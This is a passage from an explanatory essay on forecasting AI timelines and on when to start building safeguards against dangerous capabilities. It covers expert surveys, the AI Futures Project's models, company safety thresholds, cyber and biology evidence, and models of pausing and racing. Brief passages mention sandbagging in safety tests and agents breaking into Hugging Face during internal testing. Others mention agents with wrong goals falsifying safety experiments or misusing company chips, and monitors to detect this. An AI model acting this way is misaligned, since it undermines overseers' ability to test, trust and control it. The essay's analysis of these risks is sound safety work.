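The earliest survey he found dates from 1973. Almost all of the British and American computer scientists surveyed correctly expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years. A large group chose 50 years, a period that ended in 2023.

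AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of this by 2061. The 738 surveyed in 2022 gave 2060, and the 2,778 surveyed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, gave 2047.

Muehlhauser had worried that experts with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years ahead. Judging by eye, he thought the median forecast had moved back by about a year every year. Since then, the expected wait in AI Impacts' surveys has fallen from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. But the forecast date moved 13 years between the last two surveys, which were about a year apart, and that is hard to reconcile with respondents having a settled view of the remaining obstacles.

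The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The group gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. People also give later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability.

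The 2016 survey included narrower milestones, some of which can now be checked. The researchers it surveyed expected AI to beat the best human entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 34 years. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with a top human score of 90, though the exam had been public for almost a year. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

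A *forecasting panel* surveys the same people repeatedly and can score them on questions that resolve early. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

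Those dates make the forecasts look earlier than they are, because an expert who held both median views would give only a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### A model with a coding milestone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, makes its assumptions easier to inspect. Its forecasts start from the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A computer model then simulates how fast the company would progress towards systems that outperform the best experts.

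The group used to date the automated coder from METR's time horizons. It now prefers coding uplift, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. In the simplest version, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is U today, doubles its excess every d months and must reach U*, the wait is:

months = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

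Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
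| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's trial results | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's trial results | Spring 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | March 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is an advantage over using time horizons. It is much more sensitive to the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, but the earlier figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

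The group also tried extrapolating from the leading company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. The group concedes that it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his own uplift estimates.

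In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its August update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. In July, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had published no timelines update since August.

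Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, is more cautious. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a one-in-five chance of no automated coder after more than eight years. The forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no governments or companies choosing to slow down.

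### How AI 2027 has done

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, though readers often treated it as the group's central forecast.

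The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the time each change took with the time the scenario had allowed, and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

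Two of the results depend heavily on what the grader compares. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Uplift was behind schedule mainly because the authors had overestimated its starting level. They now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

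By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the change may be due to which predictions were graded, because the new grade left out the mid-2025 benchmark scores, including the miss on SWE-bench. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $105 billion in August, so the larger of them had at least $52.5 billion with four months of the year left. The scenario seems to have been wrong that China would merge its AI projects and heavily prioritise chips in mid-2026.

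Kokotajlo's record also includes *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the forecast with what happened.

### Researchers' estimates for their own projects

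Much of the disagreement about the next ten years concerns what happens after AI automates research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews on this question, held in March 2024, with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each researcher imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times the labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

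The interviewers first asked how much faster a large project from the researcher's own past would have gone, then asked about the whole field.

| Researcher | Own past project | Progress in the field | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
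| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

Even the highest answer is far below the speedup that labour alone would produce in the Jones model. With λ at 0.5, 30 times as many staff working 30 times as fast would speed up progress about 160 times. Most of the researchers expected experiments to be the main constraint, because more or faster staff would not shorten a training run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

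The researchers disagreed about how much more a team could learn from the same chips by thinking better. Researcher 5 thought that removing every bug would make experiments 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make them two to five times as fast. Part of this gap came from the definition of "bug", which can be broad enough to include running an experiment and then realising that it addressed the wrong question. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher pointed out that an experiment on GPT-2 might have missed the benefit of training on human feedback.

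Researcher 4 also expected the benefit to fade, predicting that three years' worth of progress would take about four months but ten years' worth would take three or four years. A forecast of a short burst of rapid progress therefore doesn't imply that the same person expects that pace to last a decade.

The interviewers found all five interviewees through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who already expected fast progress. The interviewees also answered before anyone had worked with AI agents that could run for days. It would be easy to ask the same people again.

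### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts could contain information that others lack. They also have reasons to exaggerate. Investors will pay more for a company that seems close to a breakthrough, and researchers may prefer to work there. Warning that powerful AI is near can also give a company influence over regulation. A forecast can still be right despite these incentives, but they make precise, checkable forecasts more valuable.

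In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025 Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found that its wording varied. Anthropic wrote in one passage that such systems "will emerge" and in another that they "could emerge as soon as" those dates. Amodei wrote in his original essay that they might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that the company meant roughly a 50% chance.

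He took "powerful AI" to include the ability to automate AI research almost completely, and said the prediction would be clearly false if no system could do this by July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected it so soon, Amodei and his fellow co-founder Jack Clark.

Greenblatt worked backwards from a March 2027 arrival to what people should see along the way, so that the forecast could be checked before 2027. On that timeline, engineers should be almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September. By September, AI should also complete most engineering tasks inside the company that take a competent engineer many months. It should automate research engineering by December.

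The available evidence falls well short of this. Kokotajlo, who expects fast progress, estimated coding uplift at only 2 in August. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of internal research tasks that take four to eight hours. The comparison isn't exact, because these are research tasks at a different company, but the difference between hours and months is too large to be explained by that alone.

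Not all of Greenblatt's own expectations have held up either. He extended METR's trend and calculated that the 50% time horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, but in May METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. He also estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR assessed that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance, which suggests that smaller productivity gains may already be having a larger effect.

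Amodei had made an earlier prediction in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed this had not happened. Anthropic's figure was still "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the end of that period. Amodei was right about the direction but perhaps a year too early.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is harder to score. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the date as an internal goal and said it might be quite wrong. A company can sensibly set a goal it has a 30% chance of meeting, so missing the goal wouldn't show that its forecast was bad.

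### Rapid progress or several decades

People who expect rapid progress usually argue that the measured trends have held for years, and that AI will soon be good enough at research to speed them up. Kokotajlo adds that people have repeatedly said deep learning was about to hit a wall. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks researchers took only a couple of years to overcome every barrier the sceptics named. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill. He expects this to matter less in AI research, where a company can generate huge amounts of data itself.

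In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, said he expected AI that could replace remote workers around 2045. He argued that the few large advances of the previous decade had each come with an enormous increase in computing power, and that the economy can't support many more increases of that size. He also doubts that AI researchers could make up for the slowdown without more chips.

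According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is that Lifland sees benchmark scores as stronger evidence of progress towards general ability. Erdil doesn't necessarily expect lower scores. Two people can therefore agree on next year's scores and differ by twenty years on when AI will be able to do most jobs.

Each side has made a characteristic error. Optimists have repeatedly assumed that an impressive ability would soon lead to general ability. Muehlhauser found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though he thought later writers often exaggerated that hype. Similarly, *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in 2025, because the models were already very good at coding tests.

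Sceptics have more often erred by assuming that a hard problem would take a long time to solve. The 2016 survey, for example, gave too late a date for the Putnam contest. Most specialists also wrongly predicted that the agents writing NeurIPS papers would get stuck on engineering errors, though both papers were rejected, which gives the sceptics some support.

Greenblatt's position is between the two. He thought powerful AI was very unlikely by early 2027 but more likely than not within ten years. He expects the last few abilities needed for full automation to take a long time, with perhaps one to four years between automating engineering and powerful AI.

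### What one or two years can show about ten

Epoch AI's article reports the best short-range test so far. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
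|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

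The forecasts of benchmark scores were quite good, with the largest miss in cybersecurity. The participants were less accurate about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with little training. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

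Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore gave no reason to trust one group's long-range dates over the other's. The questions tested whether people could extend a trend, but their long-range dates also depend on what they expect the trend to lead to.

The delay caused by a small error in pace also grows with the length of the forecast. If progress runs at 90% of the expected speed, an event predicted for one year ahead comes about six weeks late, and one predicted for ten years ahead comes 13 months late. At 65%, the delays are six and a half months and more than five years. The AI Futures Project's grades for the same scenario have ranged from 65% to 90% within six months, so it isn't yet clear from them which delays to expect.

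Muehlhauser also found in conversation that he could sometimes change a person's mind about part of an argument, such as how to allow for the field's earlier lack of investment, but the person's final date rarely changed. He suspected that people's dates didn't come from the reasons they gave, and admitted that this might be true of his own. He cited a large review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extrapolating measured trends had usually worked better than expert judgement.

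More frequent forecasts would help only if the forecasters disagreed about something that will be settled soon. In the comments on Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for AI that outperforms top experts had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. The reader asked which milestones would resolve the disagreement. Lifland agreed that the gap was somewhat concerning but didn't name any milestones.

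## From a forecast of progress to dates for dangerous capabilities

People who build safeguards have to act before Lifland and Kokotajlo settle their disagreement. They also need estimates of when AI will gain particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a hospital's network, because it may gain them years before it outperforms top experts at everything.

### Four steps to a start date

To turn a forecast of general progress into a date for starting work, a planner first forecasts general capability, for example the time horizon of the best model. The next step is to estimate how long the horizon will be when models gain a specific ability, such as attacking a network, and to compare that ability with a threshold. The planner then subtracts the lead time, which is how long the safeguard takes to build and put in place:

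start date = today + n × d − i − L

Here n is the number of times the horizon still has to double, d is the doubling time, i is how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it, and L is the lead time. If n is 4, d is 120 days, i is 60 days and L is a year, work should start in 480 − 60 − 365 = 55 days.

Each of these numbers can be wrong. The doubling time is uncertain even for the past. The value of n depends on whether the specific ability is ahead of the general trend or behind it. Breaking into computers will probably be ahead, because an agent can check immediately whether an attack has worked, while laboratory work will probably lag because it needs hands and equipment. If the planner's n is too high by one, the forecast date is too late by one doubling time.

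Internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the British and American government institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies were using internally. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model reaching outside systems during internal testing. A planner who dated the danger from the model's release would have expected it later than it came.

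Tests can also show a model crossing a capability threshold later than it actually did. A poor harness hides a model's ability, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. OpenAI watches for *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only very large harms, defined as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

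Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in both.

| | Cyber attack | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat | Is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher |
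| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
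| Anthropic | No formal threshold | Separate levels for known weapons and new ones | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams |
| Google DeepMind | Adds enough to high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past; at a second level, automates any Google AI research team at similar cost |

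Almost none of these thresholds contains a number, so two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a target was "reasonably" well defended or whether help was "meaningful". This adds uncertainty to the date, separate from uncertainty about progress.

OpenAI holds one part of the comparison constant by measuring help with biology against the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if other AI systems already offer the same help. If the baseline moved every year, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model appearing to add much.

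Companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of its framework, so a forecast of when a model will reach "Critical" depends on OpenAI's future wording as well as its models. Forecasters would do better to describe the ability they are forecasting.

### The cyber record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates these models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

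For a threshold five doublings away, that revision alone, which came after only three months, moves the expected date from 40 months away to 23.5. The 16.5-month difference is longer than many safeguards take to build.

AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a takeover would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The network had no human defenders responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

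Steady improvement at individual steps can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes a task like this. If all 32 steps must succeed and the steps are independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 96% it finishes 27% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. A forecaster would therefore get more warning from tracking the average number of steps completed than from tracking only complete attacks.

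OpenAI's own ratings moved just as fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that a successor scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach its High rating for cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

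Then, in early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company's first Critical rating for cyber came just under seven months after its first High one. At AISI's faster rate, task length would have grown only about 2.7-fold in that time, even though the two levels describe very different threats.

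The true gap was shorter than it looks if GPT-5.3-Codex was not really at High, and longer if an earlier model had reached High unnoticed. OpenAI rates its own models, so outsiders can't easily check. Still, if a safeguard against Critical abilities took 18 months to build, a team that had waited for the High rating before starting would have finished about 11 months late.

OpenAI publicly warned of High ratings one month ahead in biology and two months ahead in cybersecurity, and it raised the possibility of a Critical rating less than four weeks before confirming it. With so little warning, there is time to restrict access, but not to replace vulnerable software in hospitals or power companies.

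OpenAI released Astra, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. So some safeguards seem to have taken weeks to prepare, at least for a company that already had earlier versions and was willing to pause training while it improved them.

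### The biology trial

The best evidence on biology suggests otherwise. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted standard laboratory tasks related to those needed for misuse.

About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

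The headline percentages correspond to only four and five people who succeeded. With so few successes, even a real doubling of the success rate would have been easy to miss. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could still matter for a very dangerous ability.

By then, models already scored as well as specialists on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. Those scores probably failed to carry over to laboratory work for several reasons. A written question contains the relevant facts, whereas a novice at a bench may not notice what has gone wrong or know what to ask. Some steps depend on manual skill, and the novice also has to recognise when the model's advice is wrong. Because every stage has to work, good help with most of them may not change the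 final result, as with the 32-step network.

In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI rated a new product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology. The rating is consistent with the trial's result, because OpenAI was acting on what a model might enable, without waiting for proof, while the trial measured what novices achieved with one. But a forecaster would get very different values of n from the two, since OpenAI's rating implies that n was already zero and the trial's central result implies that models still needed an unknown number of doublings.

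The trial's models are well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. An eight-week trial also needs months of preparation and analysis, so companies will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are published. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a result that takes nine months to appear is about two doublings out of date.

### When to start

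Suppose the threshold is five doublings away. Two of METR's measured horizons are consistent with doubling times from 60 to 400 days, with a central estimate of 113 days. Models would reach the threshold in about 10 months at 60 days per doubling, 18.5 months at 113 days, and five and a half years at 400 days.

Suppose that the safeguard takes 18 months to build. A planner who relies on the central estimate has about two weeks to spare. In the fast case, the work should have started eight months ago, so starting today will leave people exposed for eight months. In the slow case, the team could wait another four years before starting.

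The fast case is unlikely, so it can't settle the question by itself. How much weight it deserves depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_late be the cost of each month between the crossing and the safeguard's completion, and C_early the cost of each month that a finished safeguard waits unused. Finishing slightly sooner saves C_late if models have already crossed the threshold, and wastes C_early if they haven't. The total expected cost is lowest when

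chance of being late = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

If a month of exposure does as much harm as a month of waiting, the planner should accept a 50% chance of being late and aim for the median date. If it does nine times as much harm, the acceptable chance is 10%. The table applies this rule to the narrower range of doubling times, 72 to 259 days, that comes from treating METR's errors as independent.

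| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Acceptable chance of being late | Safeguard ready in | Work should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 18.5 months | In two weeks |
| 4 times | 20% | 14.9 months | 3 months ago |
| 9 times | 10% | 13.5 months | 4.5 months ago |
| 19 times | 5% | 12.6 months | 5.4 months ago |

For harms as large as the ones in OpenAI's definition, the ratio could be far higher than 19. The start date should therefore be based on the median only when being late is no worse than being early, which is rarely true of a safeguard against mass harm. Once the calculated start date has passed, the practical choices are to start at once, build a simpler safeguard that is ready sooner, or delay the models.

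Starting too early also has drawbacks. In the slow case, a safeguard that a team starts today would be finished about four years before it is needed, and the team might misjudge what the models of 2032 will be like. The team could also have spent the 18 months of building it on something more urgent.

Running a safeguard before anyone needs it may cost more than building it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to the company's whole $50 billion compute budget, which it probably doesn't, it would come to $10 billion a year. According to Axios, OpenAI also admits that limits on Astra's cyber abilities will stop some businesses and agencies from using it to fix their own security weaknesses. A team can avoid much of this by building the safeguard early and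 switching it on later.

### Automated AI research as a deadline

Setting a single deadline is one way to avoid forecasting each danger separately. Clymer and colleagues argue that the point when AI agents become strong researchers and engineers is a "natural deadline" for the most important safeguards. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

The argument is that automation would make later preparation much harder. When agents do most of the research, people may understand less about how a model was trained and tested, and an agent with the wrong goals could falsify a safety experiment or use the company's chips for its own projects. Dangerous abilities might also improve faster than companies can test new safeguards or governments can respond. Someone who stole the software could keep improving it without a large research staff.

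A company reaches the paper's first threshold when it would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should understand every safety-critical detail of how its systems are made and have tools to detect agents that misuse its computers. The second threshold comes when agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. Before then, companies should have security that could stop the best-equipped thieves and should quickly report new dangers to their governments.

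Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Kokotajlo's simple model predicted an automated coder in May 2028, so on his estimate preparation should have begun by May 2026. His milestone is stricter than the first threshold, because it compares AI with all of a company's software engineers instead of half of its technical staff, so the first threshold should come sooner.

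The cyber record shows a problem with setting a single deadline for safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyber while its agents were still failing most internal research tasks that take people four to eight hours. If a safeguard against cyber attacks had been due only when AI automated research, it would have come too late.

It may also be too early for some other safeguards. The best available estimates suggest that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, and research could become automated so gradually that no single point stands out. Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They say the second threshold may never arrive, that growing automation is unlikely to catch developers off guard, and that their thresholds are meant to help people communicate, not to trigger action.

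Better AI will probably make safety research faster, which could also be an argument for waiting. But the speedup depends on people being able to trust the agents that do the research, and checking this is one of the jobs that has to come first. The two-year figure has weaker support. The paper supports it best for security against well-resourced attackers, which it forecasts will take years. OpenAI strengthened some of Astra's protections in weeks, so the deadline seems most useful for slower work such as security against those attackers.

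### How much time pacing could buy

If a start date has already passed, slowing AI development could recover some of the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. Gan models catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI, so the results don't directly cover cyber attacks or weapons that people make with AI's help.

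The model covers the period from when AI automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and other published estimates of the danger are much lower. In the model, a company's compute doubles every six months, with half used to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

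Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger from every later model. The regulator wants to keep the risk below a ceiling of about 5% a month for the industry, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a foreign rival takes the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If all the compute went to safety research, knowledge would grow by 0.236 a month on a logarithmic scale, so the least possible time is

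ln 57 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The company has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

Gan then finds a policy that comes close to this limit. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its original development schedule. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at 69% it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing until the end of month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a different policy would reduce that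 loss to 4.1%.

In the model, at the usual level of safety research, an extra month of delay is most valuable at the start and does more harm than good after month 15.9. By then the current AI model is already dangerous, and little of the danger from later models remains to be prevented. Gan also tested the case for waiting by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during the period and that half of any early knowledge stops being useful. The best time for a year's pause moved to month 9.2, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

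The model assumes that safety knowledge starts at zero, so it can't directly show the value of earlier work. But its figures imply that a year of research at the usual 5% share would supply about a quarter of the knowledge the final model needs. A company that did this work before automating its engineers would have less to do in the most dangerous months.

### Why one company slows so little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers why companies don't slow down by themselves. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier makes a company more likely to win it. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

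The model measures this by how much risk must fall for a company to accept another month of delay. Under a shared rule, the three companies would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25% a month in cumulative hazard, which just offsets the cost of waiting for their money. A racing company needs a reduction of 8.3%. Of that, 0.75 percentage points come from impatience and ignoring the danger to others, and about 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize.

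| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no advantage from finishing early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

If only one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the full rule. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. More safety work could still help. If every company spent 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would fall to about 54%, even though the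 companies would race harder.

The model isn't independent evidence that companies race this fast, because Gan set the strength of the competition to reproduce the 18-month race. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the chance to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The limit on delay matters more for planning. A foreign rival a year behind would remove most of the common rule's benefit.

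Real pauses have been much shorter. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, and that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks. A six-week delay is a little over a third of a doubling at 113 days per doubling, and would close less than a fifth of the eight-month gap in the worked example's fast case.

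### Fixed dates or tests

A government could require a safeguard by a fixed date, such as January 2028, or as soon as a test shows that models have reached a certain level of capability. The second approach seems to make forecasting unnecessary, and OpenAI favours a version of it. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on capability, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models exceeded each limit.

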